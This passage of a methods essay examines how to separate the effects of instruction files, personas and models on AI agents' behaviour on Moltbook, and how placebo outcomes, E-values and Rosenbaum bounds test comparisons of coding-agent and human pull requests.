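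For a claim about deployed systems, the instructions are part of the agent. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, defends this view by arguing that if agents were reducible to the language model, they wouldn't need the software and files around it. Amin, Salminen and Jansen (2026), in *How to Model AI Agents as Personas?*, likewise count differences that come from prompts, skills and posting histories as genuine diversity among agents. A moderator deciding whether to admit these agents will have to deal with the 11.1% and the 3.2%, and has no reason to adjust them. However, such a claim can go out of date as soon as somebody edits a file.

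*When Agents Talk* (2026) also treats the files as part of what defines an agent, but emphasizes that humans write them. It compares a Moltbook agent to a "programmable persona" and notes that harmful posts need not reflect the agent's own intent. On this view, findings about deployed agents also partly describe their operators.

Both positions are right about their own claims. The mistake is to measure deployed agents and then draw conclusions about models, as people did when they took Crustafarianism as a sign of what AI does when left alone. Some claims require adjusting for only some of the instructions. To predict how OpenClaw agents would behave on a different forum, a researcher should adjust for Moltbook's checklist but not for the agents' persona files, which would go with them.

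### Six changes to Moltbook's files

Zerhoudi and colleagues used changes in Moltbook's files to try to separate the effects of the instructions from those of the models. They collected 41 Wayback Machine snapshots dated 30 January to 5 March 2026: 27 of skill.md, 12 of heartbeat.md and 2 of rules.md. They identified six changes by comparing each snapshot with the one before, and measured activity in the seven days before and after each change, though they had only four days of data after the last one.

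| Date | Change | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | At most 100 comments a day, 20 seconds apart | None visible |
| 5 February | Heartbeat every 30 minutes instead of every few hours | Posts with any comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% |
| 8 February | In an agent's first 24 hours, at most 3 posts, 20 comments and 1 new community | First-day actions per new agent fell 88%, from 32.91 to 3.96 |
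| 14 February | No cryptocurrency promotion in the general community | Cryptocurrency posts there fell 83%, from 24,055 to 4,167 a day; their share fell from 40.5% to 35.7% |
| 25 February | Math puzzles to verify new posts; looser advice on following others | Posts rose 160%, from 12,176 to 31,629 a day; spam rose from 8.3% to 15.6% |
| About 1 March | Redesigned heartbeat checklist | Posts fell 48%, from 33,868 to 17,616 a day |

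They conclude that hard constraints and explicit steps change behavior, while soft guidance, such as advice to upvote good posts, has no effect until it becomes a step in the checklist. They classify behavior that shifted after a change, such as posting volume, spam and upvoting, as instruction-driven, and behavior that persisted through all six changes as model-driven. The model-driven behaviors include agents' similar self-descriptions, flattering tone, uniform vocabulary and absence from their own threads.

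### How much the changes explain

These are before-and-after comparisons without a control group. The changes also came so close together that at least five of the six comparisons have another change inside their two-week window, and an interrupted time series couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The evidence for the effect of the caps on new agents is some of the weakest, even though the figure is the most impressive. The number of new agents rose from 24,478 in the week before the caps to 68,629 in the week after, so the two averages describe different populations. The earlier week also includes the surge in comments of 4–6 February, when agents posted 2.2 million comments in a single day.

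The fall is also too large for the caps to explain easily. Posts per new agent fell only from 3.78 to 3.57, which is still above the supposed maximum of 3, but comments per new agent fell from about 29 to 0.4. A cap of 20 comments affects only agents that would have written more, so it could bring the average down to 0.4 by itself only if fewer than 2% of the earlier agents had written almost all of the comments. Either that was the case, and the caps (or the end of the flood) stopped a few hundred accounts and barely affected the typical newcomer, or something else caused most of the drop. Comments on the whole site fell below 10,000 a day around 11 February, so established agents, which the caps didn't cover, must also have nearly stopped commenting, unless the crawler missed their comments.

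Those established agents could have served as a control group. A better comparison would follow the same agents from before to after the 24-hour mark. If the caps were limiting their activity, it should jump when the caps expire.

For the cryptocurrency rule, the other posts in the same community can serve as a rough control. If cryptocurrency posts were 40.5% of the total before and 35.7% after, the other posts must have fallen from about 35,300 to 7,500 a day, or by 79%. Cryptocurrency posts fell by 83%. If they had fallen by the same proportion as the other posts, there would have been about 5,100 a day instead of 4,167, so the rule appears to have reduced them by about 18%. This estimate assumes that both kinds of post would have declined at the same rate without the rule, which is doubtful because the "before" week includes a surge of posting on 11–12 February.

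The fall in posting after the checklist redesign partly reversed the rise after the previous change. Posts rose from 12,176 a day to more than 30,000 after 25 February, then fell to 17,616, still 45% above the starting level. If the surge was temporary, posting would have fallen in March whatever the checklist contained. The date of the redesign is also uncertain, because the new version first appears in the archive on 5 March. Zerhoudi and colleagues put the change at about 1 March but split the data on the 5th, so the new checklist may already have been in use for part of their "before" period.

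The redesign added a rule against posting "just because it's been a while", made replying to activity on one's own posts the top priority, and included a step for upvoting. Zerhoudi and colleagues attribute the whole fall in posting to the rule against posting, but these instructions were introduced together, so the data can't separate their effects.

The redesign is also the best test of whether agents follow the checklist's steps, and the results are not encouraging. The share of threads in which the author took part fell from 13.1% to 12.7%, although replying was now the top priority. The share of comments with an upvote rose from 4.4% to 4.8%, but the share of posts with one fell from 62.5% to 60.9%. Most posts were already getting upvotes when upvoting was only soft guidance, so agents hadn't ignored that guidance. Zerhoudi and colleagues suggest that four days may be too short for the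 new steps to affect replies, and the same may be true of upvotes.

"Hard constraint" also covers both limits that a server enforces and limits that are only written in a file. If a server refuses an agent's fourth post, the cap works whatever the agent reads, and its effect comes from the platform's software. A written limit works only if the agent follows it. The comment limit of 31 January seems to have been neither enforced nor followed. The four accounts that Li found flooding the forum on 5 February posted many times the 400 comments that the limit would have allowed them in total that day.

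### Why persistence doesn't identify the model

An agent's behavior may depend on its model, its persona file, Moltbook's files and the platform's design. If someone edits one of Moltbook's files and a behavior stays the same, we learn that this edit didn't affect it. The behavior could still come from the model, the persona file, the platform or the unedited parts of Moltbook's files.

Posting in the general community, for example, persisted through all six changes, so by the rule above it should be model-driven. Yet Zerhoudi and colleagues reasonably attribute it to the instructions, because every code example had "general" in it. They also classify post authors' absence from their own threads as model-driven in one passage but attribute it to a missing checklist step in another.

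The instruction files may also be a source of agents' similar self-descriptions. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, 62.0% of agents describe themselves in terms of AI or technology. In ClawHub's copy of Moltbook's registration example, the description field is filled with "What you do", and an AI assistant that completes it literally will write that it is an AI assistant. Agents write this description when they register, so later changes to the instructions would not alter an existing agent's description, even if the instructions had determined every word of it.

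None of the six changes was mainly about tone or vocabulary either. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe their observations of vocabulary as qualitative. The case that tone comes from the model is somewhat stronger than the rest, because OpenClaw's default persona file explicitly discourages sycophancy. If agents with that file still flatter each other, the model is a likely cause, though Moltbook's advice to be a friend who shows up could also contribute.

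Wang, Lester and Srivastava (2026) show in *The Story Shapes the Agent* how strongly an unchanging context can influence behavior. They built three text games with the same structure and four types of action but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a murder mystery. Three models played the games with ten personas, for 1,890 sessions in all. The story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did. With all three models, agents talked most in the outbreak, read most when fixing the computer and ran the most tests in the murder mystery.

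The models' fondness for testing in the murder mystery was partly a response to the story. A researcher who had used only that story might have called it a basic trait of language models, because it persisted across many personas and all three models. Moltbook data has the same limitation, since every agent there is in the same context, a social network for AI agents. The models' training presumably determines how they respond to a context, so the behavior can't be attributed to the model or the context alone.

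### Varying personality, model and rules on Moltbook

Researchers can separate these influences directly by setting up agents that differ in known ways. Wilson and colleagues ran 13 OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each. All 13 had the same seven-step checklist. One was a control with OpenClaw's default files, running on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Four had different persona files, four ran on different models, and four had extra operating rules. Each of those last four had a different combination of high or low autonomy, with or without memory.

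| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per message | Questions per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | | 92 | 7.8 | 10.8 | 8 |
| Oracle | Persona | 9 | 0.0 | 3.2 | 5 |
| Explainer | Persona | 261 | 6.2 | 10.6 | 9 |
| Contrarian | Persona | 122 | 23.4 | 32.7 | 7 |
| Mirror | Persona | 84 | 4.8 | 7.7 | 4 |
| Opus 4.7 | Model | 216 | 2.1 | 16.3 | 5 |
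| Sonnet 4.6 | Model | 191 | 1.6 | 20.2 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | Model | 96 | 0.0 | 15.4 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | Model | 144 | 2.6 | 13.6 | 6 |
| Maverick | High autonomy, memory | 89 | 18.6 | 6.3 | 8 |
| Sentinel | Low autonomy, memory | 85 | 5.0 | 4.8 | 4 |
| Drifter | High autonomy, no memory | 66 | 5.1 | 5.8 | 5 |
| Ghost | Low autonomy, no memory | 93 | 5.3 | 7.0 | 11 |

Wilson and colleagues conclude that personality is the dominant influence, because message length varied 28-fold between Oracle and Explainer. This is good evidence that agents follow their persona files. But Oracle's file says that one precise sentence beats a paragraph, while Explainer's includes instructions to give complete answers and to structure long responses. The files for Contrarian and Mirror have no instructions about length, and those two agents averaged 122 and 84 words. The four models varied more, from 96 to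 216 words. Whether personality matters more than model therefore depends on how extreme the chosen personas were.

Oracle's file also forbids questions, and Oracle asked none. GPT 5.4 asked none either, though it had the default persona and no such rule. Someone who read only their posts would see the same trait in both agents, but it came from the instructions in Oracle's case and probably from the model in GPT 5.4's.

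The main weakness is that each condition had only one agent. Four hundred sessions give a precise description of that agent, but they don't show how much two agents with identical files would differ. Ghost, for instance, had instructions to be cautious about joining communities, yet it took part in more of them than any other agent. Wilson and colleagues suggest this happened because Ghost had no memory and so couldn't form habits. But Drifter had no memory either and took part in only five communities, so chance is at least as good an explanation. The agents without memory may also have remembered more than intended, because OpenClaw kept one continuous session for each agent between visits.

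The prompts that started each session are also a confounder. The control was prompted to engage according to its persona file, while the four agents on other models were prompted only to engage with the platform. All four asked fewer questions than the control and disagreed more often. The cause could be a difference between Gemini and the other models, or a few words in the prompt. Comparisons among the four are safer because their prompts were identical.

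Wilson and colleagues tried each new persona on only one model and each new model with only one persona, so they can't tell whether a persona has the same effect on every model. In *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations*, Roytburg and Ippolito (2026) rotated five models among 43 personas in a simulated network, so that the same persona ran on different models. They based the personas on real Moltbook agents and measured how many comments each agent's posts received across 214 simulations.

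| Models in the simulation | Variation explained by model | Variation explained by persona |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 10.2% | 8.6% |
| Three | 15.6% | 7.0% |
| Four | 31.7% | 5.6% |

Here the model mattered more. Roytburg and Ippolito suggest that its influence grows as more models are added, but the choice of models may explain some of the increase. The four-model simulations always included both gpt-oss-20b, which attracted the most comments, and Magistral-Small, which attracted the fewest, whereas only one in ten of the possible pairs contains both. A classifier identified the model behind a text 92% of the time from five options, and the persona 33% of the time from 43.

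*Stable Personas* reports nearly the reverse. In *Stable Personas* (2026), the assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in scores for how strongly a model expressed it, and the choice of model explained at most 2.6%. These studies don't contradict each other, because the share of variation due to personas is:

V(persona) / [V(persona) + V(model) + V(everything else)]

The share of an agent's behavior that comes from its instructions depends on the personas, models and outcomes studied, so a study can measure it only for those. It will be higher if the personas are more extreme, the models are more similar, or the persona directly describes the outcome.

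### Checks for instruction effects

The easiest check is to search the agents' output for distinctive phrases of five or six words from their instruction files, and for defaults such as a post titled "Hello Moltbook!". Common phrases will match by accident, so researchers should compare the matches with posts from before the phrase entered the file, or with text from the same model without the file. A lack of matches doesn't rule out an effect, because models paraphrase. It also helps to read the files and ask what a person who followed them exactly would do.

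Researchers should archive the files from the first day, ideally every hour, and record the exact time of each change and which version each agent had. Agents fetch heartbeat.md from the server, but skill.md is stored on the operator's computer, and ClawHub still carries a copy with the old four-hour schedule. Some agents may therefore have kept the old instructions long after 5 February. This makes a before-and-after comparison less reliable, but agents with old copies could provide the missing control group if they were otherwise similar to the rest. Persona files aren't public, so researchers would have to ask operators for them.

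Deleting or rewording a single instruction can show which words affect an agent's behavior. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, some personas behaved consistently across all three stories because their descriptions contained words that matched an available action, such as "conversation" for talking. Replacing those words in one such persona, while keeping its psychological content, reduced its consistency by 95%. To test whether agents welcome newcomers spontaneously, a researcher could remove the advice to welcome them from half of the test agents and see whether that half still does it.

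For a claim about models, the best test is to run different models with the same instructions and different instructions on the same model, in every combination. Two models, two persona files and ten agents in each combination would need 40 agents. The researcher should start all of them with the same prompt and calculate the margin of error from differences between agents, not between posts. The test for an interaction is whether the persona file makes the same difference on both models:

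(model A, file 1 − model A, file 2) − (model B, file 1 − model B, file 2)

In the invented example about identity, this is (12 − 3) − (8 − 2) = 3 points, so the default file has a larger effect on model A.

A software team could do the same by hiding the project's AGENTS.md file from its coding agent on a random half of tasks. The result wouldn't depend on why the team wrote the file, as it would in a comparison of projects with and without one.

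## Testing what adjustment leaves behind

The margin of error on a result covers only chance, even after a researcher has carefully matched, weighted or followed cases over time. It doesn't account for biases that remain, such as people delegating the easy jobs to agents, or undetected agents having written half of the "human" code. Researchers can find some of these biases by repeating the analysis under different conditions, and they can calculate how strong a hidden bias would have to be to overturn the result. Russo's study of pull requests included an unusually long list of such checks, and some of them changed the answer.

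### Do repositories differ more over agents' work?

Most studies of coding agents compare averages, such as merge rates. Russo instead asked whether repositories vary more in how long they take to deal with agents' pull requests than with people's. Some repositories deal with a pull request in minutes, while others take weeks.

The outcome is the wait, meaning the hours from the opening of a pull request to its merge or closure. A multilevel model splits each wait into parts:

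log(1 + wait) = average + adjustments + repository offset + remainder

The adjustments are for the size of the change and for the repository's popularity, language, agent activity, codebase size and age. The repository offset is how much slower or faster than average a repository is after those adjustments. The remainder is the variation among pull requests in the same repository. If τ² is the variance of the offsets and σ² is the variance of the remainders, then:

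share of variation between repositories = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

This is the intraclass correlation from the design effect, but with pull requests grouped by repository instead of by author. In Russo's illustration, three pull requests in one repository take 1, 2 and 4 hours to resolve, and three in another take 20, 40 and 80 hours. On a logarithmic scale, the times are equally spread out within each repository, but the typical times differ by a factor of 20, so most of the variation is between repositories.

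Russo fitted the model separately to agent and human pull requests from the same 280 repositories.

| | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 10,623 | 36,102 |
| Variance between repositories (τ²) | 1.09 | 0.62 |
| Variance within repositories (σ²) | 2.53 | 3.00 |
| Share between repositories | 0.30 | 0.17 |

The variance between repositories is 1.76 times as large for agents as for humans (95% confidence interval 1.41 to 2.18). When waits last several hours, agents' work takes about eight times as long in a slow repository (one standard deviation above the average) as in a fast one (one standard deviation below). For human work, the factor is about five. These figures don't show whether agents wait longer than people on average, because the variance ratio could be 1.76 even if agents waited less in every repository.

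### Equal follow-up

Russo's human data included long waits that the agent data couldn't include, because the last agent outcome dates from 30 July 2025 and the human outcomes continue for another eleven months. An agent pull request opened on 1 July and still open at the end of the month has no recorded wait, so it is excluded, while a human one opened the same day and closed at Christmas is included with a wait of nearly six months.

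The common cutoff counts human pull requests resolved after 30 July as still open, which removed 3,163 of 39,271 (8.1%). The variance between repositories fell from 0.78 to 0.62 for humans and stayed at 1.09 for agents, so the ratio of agent to human variance rose from 1.39 to 1.76. Unequal follow-up had hidden about half of the ratio's excess over 1. In a study of average waits, unequal follow-up would have exaggerated how long people wait compared with agents.

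A common end date still doesn't give every pull request the same follow-up. The median agent pull request dates from 11 June and the median human one from 24 June, which left 50 and 36 days for a decision. When Russo kept only pull requests with at least 30 days of follow-up, the ratio was 1.98 (1.42 to 2.67) in the 173 repositories that still had enough data. A stricter approach would be to record the status of every pull request exactly 30 days after it opened. Another is a survival model, which counts a pull request still open after 40 days as a wait of at least 40 days instead of dropping it. Russo didn't fit one, so the longest waits are missing from both groups.

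### Other scales and samples

Analysts make many small choices, such as how to scale the outcome, and a reader should know whether the result depends on them. The table shows what happened to the variance ratio when Russo changed one choice at a time.

| Change | Repositories | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 280 | 1.76 (1.41 to 2.18) |
| Log of minutes instead of hours | 280 | 1.55 (1.26 to 1.89) |
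| Rank of each wait instead of its length | 280 | 1.47 (1.19 to 1.83) |
| Raw hours | 280 | 1.89 (0.83 to 3.75) |
| Also adjust for creation date | 280 | 1.84 (1.46 to 2.28) |
| Only dates when both groups were active | 183 | 1.49 (1.14 to 2.01) |
| Equal numbers of agent and human pull requests | 280 | 1.80 (1.42 to 2.31) |
| Also adjust for team size and automated testing | 280 | 2.00 (1.56 to 2.49) |

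The scale matters because many agent pull requests close almost at once. In the part of AIDev that covers popular repositories, 57.7% of merged agent pull requests were merged within six minutes. On the log(1 + hours) scale, the difference between one minute and 30 minutes is 0.39, and the difference between one day and ten days is 2.27. On the log(1 + minutes) scale, the same differences are 2.74 and 2.30. Choosing between the scales partly means deciding whether a half-hour delay matters.

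Raw hours give the highest estimate in the first four rows, but the interval includes 1 because a few very long waits dominate the variance. This doesn't contradict the other rows, but anyone who cares about total hours of delay rather than proportional delay can't conclude much from these data.

The figure of 1.49 is harder to interpret. Restricting each repository to overlapping dates also removed 97 repositories, so the fall could come from the dates or from the change of sample. Adjusting for the date while keeping all the repositories raised the ratio slightly. Running the original analysis on the 183 remaining repositories would show which explanation is right.

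A leave-one-out check repeats the analysis without each repository in turn. Here the ratio stayed between 1.71 and 1.80, so no single repository produced it. Another of Russo's results was less stable: in a larger sample of agent pull requests, differences between repositories accounted for a 0.39 share of the variation, but removing one repository lowered that share to 0.31.

Checks like these are more convincing when the researcher reports all of them, including the unfavorable ones. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026), another comparison of agent and human pull requests, lists dozens of alternative estimates with the question each one addresses. They include separate results for each of the three largest agent groups and results that weight every repository equally. But alternative estimates don't remove a bias that they all share. For instance, if developers delegate different tasks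 in different repositories, measuring waits in hours instead of minutes doesn't correct for that.

### Placebo outcomes

A placebo outcome is one that the supposed cause couldn't have affected. Epidemiologists call it a negative control outcome. If the usual analysis still finds an effect on it, something other than the supposed cause produced that result.

Peng Ding's textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) describes a good example. Older people who got a flu vaccine were much less likely to be hospitalized or die in the following season, even after adjustment for recorded characteristics. Jackson and colleagues looked at the weeks before flu began to spread, when the vaccine could have done little, and found an even larger apparent benefit. The vaccinated people must have already been healthier.

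*Negative controls and how to use them* (Bots, Schultze and colleagues, 2026) gives two conditions for a placebo outcome. The supposed cause must not affect it, and it must be subject to the same biases as the real outcome. An early study of smoking and lung cancer used car accidents as a placebo outcome and found almost no association between smoking and accidents, as expected from biology. Ding considers this weaker evidence than the flu study, because a gene that caused both smoking and cancer probably wouldn't cause car accidents, so the test would have missed it.

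Russo used the size of the change as a placebo outcome, since the author largely determines it before reviewers see it. The between-repository share of variation in the number of changed lines was 0.10 higher for agents than for humans (95% confidence interval 0.05 to 0.15). For waits, the share was 0.13 higher (0.08 to 0.18). Repositories therefore seem to differ more in the agent work they receive than in the human work they receive, so part of the difference in waits may exist before review begins.

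The 0.03 difference between 0.13 and 0.10 can't be attributed to review. Penning de Vries and Groenwold (2023) warn in *Negative controls* that the bias in a placebo outcome may differ in size, and even direction, from the bias in the real one. The model for waits already adjusts for size, so the placebo result is a reason to suspect other differences in the work, such as its difficulty. Russo also ran the placebo test before aligning the follow-up, when the figure for waits was about 0.14. The estimates have overlapping intervals, and Russo didn't test the difference between them.

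Pull request size is a valid placebo for the claim that repositories review agents' work less evenly, because review comes after the code is written. It isn't valid for a claim about how agents write code, because a tendency to write long changes would be part of the effect. A researcher could also test the claim about review on the pull requests that people who launch agents wrote themselves in the year before they first used one. If the waits on those pull requests already varied unusually from one repository to the next, agents can't be the reason.

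A placebo test that finds no effect doesn't prove that the comparison is unbiased either. The sample may be too small to reveal a bias, or two biases may cancel out. Bots and colleagues recommend deciding in advance what will count as a null result, so that nobody can call a gap of 0.04 negligible after seeing it.

They also describe using dozens of placebo tests to estimate how wrong an analysis usually is. Suppose 40 comparisons that should show no gap between agents and humans show an average gap of 3 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 2 points. A 6-point gap in a real outcome is then only 1.5 standard deviations above what bias alone tends to produce, even if its ordinary p-value is very small.

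### Explanations that contain the outcome

Another check is to add a variable to the model that might explain the difference and see whether the difference shrinks. Russo tried several such variables, and the results show that this check can easily go wrong when the added variable depends on the outcome.

Very fast merges are an obvious possible explanation for the agent–human difference in the between-repository share. In the records before alignment, 9.6% of agent pull requests were merged within two minutes with no recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of human ones. Adding an indicator for these merges left the difference at 0.14. This result can't show how much fast merges contribute, because a merge within two minutes is by definition a short wait, so the indicator contains part of the outcome.

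Looking only at merged pull requests that drew a review or comment is somewhat better, because it leaves out most of the instant merges. The variance ratio among these was 1.78 (1.24 to 2.50) in 138 repositories. However, this sample has its own selection problem, because how often pull requests draw comments varies a great deal between repositories, and the comments come after the pull request opens.

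The launcher's role is a safer variable because it is usually settled before the work starts. Owners or members of the repository launched 43.8% of agent pull requests and wrote 27.8% of human ones. The true gap is probably larger, because the launcher is unknown for about a fifth of agent pull requests, nearly all of them Devin's. Among agent pull requests with a known launcher, the share is about 55%. Owners may simply merge what their agents produce, which would make waits for agent work vary more between repositories if some have many such owners and others have none. Adding the launcher's role removed none of the variance between repositories in agents' waits and 10% of the variance in rejections. The role is only a rough stand-in for the right to merge one's own work, so this result doesn't rule out the explanation.

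Russo also counted the commits that landed on the target branch while each pull request was open, as a measure of how busy the project was. Suppose a branch gets two commits every day. A pull request open for one day will have a count of 2, and one open for ten days a count of 20. The count "predicts" the wait almost perfectly, even though the branch was equally busy throughout.

Adjusting for this count is close to adjusting for the wait itself. The count appeared to explain 20.4% of the variance between repositories and cut the variance within them from 2.62 to 0.93. When Russo instead counted commits in the seven days after each pull request opened, that count and the other proxies together explained only 1.5% of the variance between repositories. The relationship also changed sign, and pull requests on busier branches were resolved sooner. Many pull requests close within seven days, so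 a count from the week before they opened would be safer still.

### The E-value

A list of possible confounders is never complete, so sensitivity analysis instead calculates how strong an unmeasured confounder would have to be to produce the result by itself.

Suppose that agents' code needs fixing twice as often as humans' after every available adjustment, a risk ratio of 2, and that the true cause is rushed work. Let A be the number of times more common rushed work is among the agents' tasks, and let B be the number of times more often rushed work needs fixing. If agents have no effect of their own, the largest risk ratio that rushing can produce is:

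A × B / (A + B − 1)

The E-value is the answer when A and B are equal and just large enough to produce the observed risk ratio, RR:

E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 2, this is 2 + √2 ≈ 3.41. Rushed work would have to be 3.41 times as common among agents' tasks as among humans', and need fixing 3.41 times as often as other work. One ratio can be smaller if the other is larger, so 2.5 and 6 would also be enough, but neither can be below 2. These figures assume that all the agents' tasks were rushed. If only half were, the same two ratios of 3.41 would produce a risk ratio of just 1.63.

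The risk ratio for fast merges is 9.6 / 2.9 = 3.3, with an E-value of 6.1. Owners and members are 1.6 times as common among the agents' launchers as among human authors, or 2.3 times if every unidentified launcher was an owner or member. Both figures are below 3.3, so the launcher's role alone can't explain the whole gap, no matter how quickly owners merge their own work. A narrower trait, such as having set up automatic merging, could still explain it. These figures come from slightly different sets of repositories.

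VanderWeele and Mathur (2020), in *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, recommend also reporting the E-value for the end of the confidence interval nearest to no effect. For example, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' odds ratio of 1.62 for agents' code needing a fix has an E-value of 2.62, but the lower limit of 1.10 has an E-value of only 1.43. A fairly weak confounder could therefore move the confidence interval to include no difference.

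They also recommend naming the likely confounders, which helps determine the direction of the bias, something the E-value doesn't show. *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that developers may give agents well-scoped tasks that are easy to test. Such tasks presumably need fewer fixes, so this confounder would make agents look better than they are and can't explain a result in which they look worse.

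For using the E-value formula with merge rates, *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends inverting ratios below 1, and taking the square root of an odds ratio when the outcome is common, as merging is. The result also depends on which outcome the researcher counts. In Watanabe and colleagues' study, maintainers merged 83.8% of the pull requests that developers made with Claude Code and 91.0% of their other pull requests. The inverted ratio for merges is 1.09, with an E-value of 1.39. In the same data, maintainers rejected 16.2% and 9.0%, a ratio of 1.8, with an E-value of 3.0. Both E-values are valid, because a confounder that makes merging 1.39 times as likely is already strong when most pull requests get merged, but an author could easily report whichever sounds better.

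There is no E-value above which a result is safe from unmeasured confounding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* concedes to critics that the E-value is calculated entirely from the risk ratio or its confidence limits, so it adds no evidence about whether a strong confounder exists. The E-value also depends on what the study has already adjusted for, which makes E-values from different studies hard to compare. VanderWeele and Mathur add that with three or four important unmeasured confounders, researchers probably can't answer the question from the data at all.

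### Rosenbaum bounds

Rosenbaum bounds work similarly for matched pairs. For example, a study might have 100 pairs of similar changes, one by an agent and one by a person, where exactly one change in each pair later needed a fix, and in 65 pairs it was the agent's. If the matching was perfect and agents make no difference, the task that was going to need a fix had a 50% chance of going to the agent, and a count as high as 65 would be very unlikely.

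The method relaxes the assumption of perfect matching by letting one task in a pair have up to Γ (gamma) times the other's odds of going to the agent. The probability that the troublesome task went to the agent can then be as high as Γ / (1 + Γ), and the researcher recalculates the p-value for that worst case.

| Γ | Highest chance that the agent got the troublesome task | Worst-case p-value |
|---|---|---|
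| 1 | 50% | 0.001 |
| 1.3 | 57% | 0.04 |
| 1.5 | 60% | 0.15 |

The result stops being significant at a Γ of about 1.32, which *Sharpening the Rosenbaum Sensitivity Bounds* (2020) calls the sensitivity value. That is a small amount of bias for a result with such a low p-value. If developers' hunches sent the more troublesome of two similar tasks to the agent 57% of the time instead of 50%, the 65 could be due to chance.

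A result can be correct even if its sensitivity value is low. *A First Course in Causal Inference* applies the method to matched data on a job training program, where the effect on earnings loses significance at a Γ of only 1.23. Yet a randomized experiment on the program gave nearly the same estimate as the matched data.

The bounds can also be too pessimistic. They allow the worst possible bias in every pair, but a few pairs may be badly biased and the rest hardly at all, as *Sensitivity Analysis for Quantiles of Hidden Biases in Matched Observational Studies* (2023) points out. *Reconciling Overt Bias and Hidden Bias in Sensitivity Analysis* (2023) shows that the bounds can overstate the problem when the pairs match only approximately, as most pairs of pull requests do.

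Both methods address only confounding, so they can't correct for unequal follow-up, mislabelled authors or a poor measure of the outcome. For example, after VeeReview's instrument failed its calibration, no value of Γ could have made its results reliable.

### A hidden cause for the variance ratio

Neither method applies to Russo's main result. The 1.76 is a ratio of variances, not of risks, so the E-value formula would give a meaningless number. But we can still calculate how large a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. The variance between repositories is 0.47 higher for agents. To explain that whole difference, a hidden factor that affected only agents' waits would have to account for 43% of the agents' variance of 1.09.

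For comparison, Russo's model for the larger agent sample adjusted for the size, type and date of each pull request, whether it received a comment, which agent wrote it, and the repository's popularity, language and activity. Together, these adjustments removed 41% of the variance between repositories. The hidden factor would have to matter about as much as all of them combined.

Differences between the agents might come close. Most repositories in the larger sample (285 of 392) received work from only one of the five agents, and the comparison with humans doesn't adjust for which one. Suppose half of the repositories use one agent and the other half use an agent whose typical waits are four times as long. The repository offsets would then differ by log 4, or 1.39, which would add (1.39 / 2)² = 0.48 to the variance between repositories, even if every repository treated agents identically.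 Human contributors differ too, but a repository usually has several of them, so their differences partly average out.

Russo lists this among the possible explanations. The 41% already includes the effect of which agent did the work, so the choice of agent probably explains only part of the difference. An easy check would be to add the choice of agent to the agents' side of the comparison and see how far 1.76 falls.

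### Wording the conclusion

Lin and colleagues recommend starting with the claim and asking what evidence it needs, instead of starting with the available data. This also helps when writing up a result. Here is what different levels of evidence would support in this case.

| Evidence | Wording |
|---|---|
| Complete records and reliable labels | "In these repositories, 9.6% of agent pull requests and 2.9% of human ones merged within two minutes without a recorded review or comment." |
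| Adjustment for recorded differences | "After adjustment for size and repository characteristics, waits varied more between repositories for agents' pull requests than for humans'." |
| Checks on follow-up, scale and sample | "The direction held on log and rank scales, with ratios of roughly 1.5 to 2.1." |
| A placebo outcome that also shows a gap | "Part of the difference may arise before review." |
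| A valid placebo with no gap, and no plausible confounder strong enough | "Uneven review of agents' work probably contributes to the difference." |
| Random assignment of tasks | "Giving a task to an agent instead of a person changed the wait." |

Russo's evidence goes as far as the fourth row of the table. Russo notes that the remaining variance doesn't establish a cause, although the paper's title, that the repository matters for coding agents, could be read as a causal claim. Even if the cause is unknown, knowing the repository helps more in predicting how long an agent's pull request will wait than how long a person's will.

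The wording should also state the sample's limits. *Testing with Coding Agents* analyzes only merged pull requests, from 391 of the 22,932 repositories with agent activity, so its findings describe what those projects accepted after review, not what agents first submitted. It also calls its comparison group "primarily human-authored", which is more accurate than "human".

Claims of no difference need the most care. For the number of review rounds, Russo's variance ratio was 1.16, with an interval from 0.94 to 1.43. This result supports "we found no clear difference" but not "repositories are equally consistent in how much they review agents and people", because the data are compatible with a variance 43% larger for agents. To claim equality, a researcher has to choose, before seeing the data, a range that counts as equal, such as 0.9 to 1.1, and then show that the ratio lies inside it. *Reviewing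 Beyond the Change* uses tests of this kind and marks any p-value between 0.045 and 0.055 as too close to the significance threshold for a firm conclusion.
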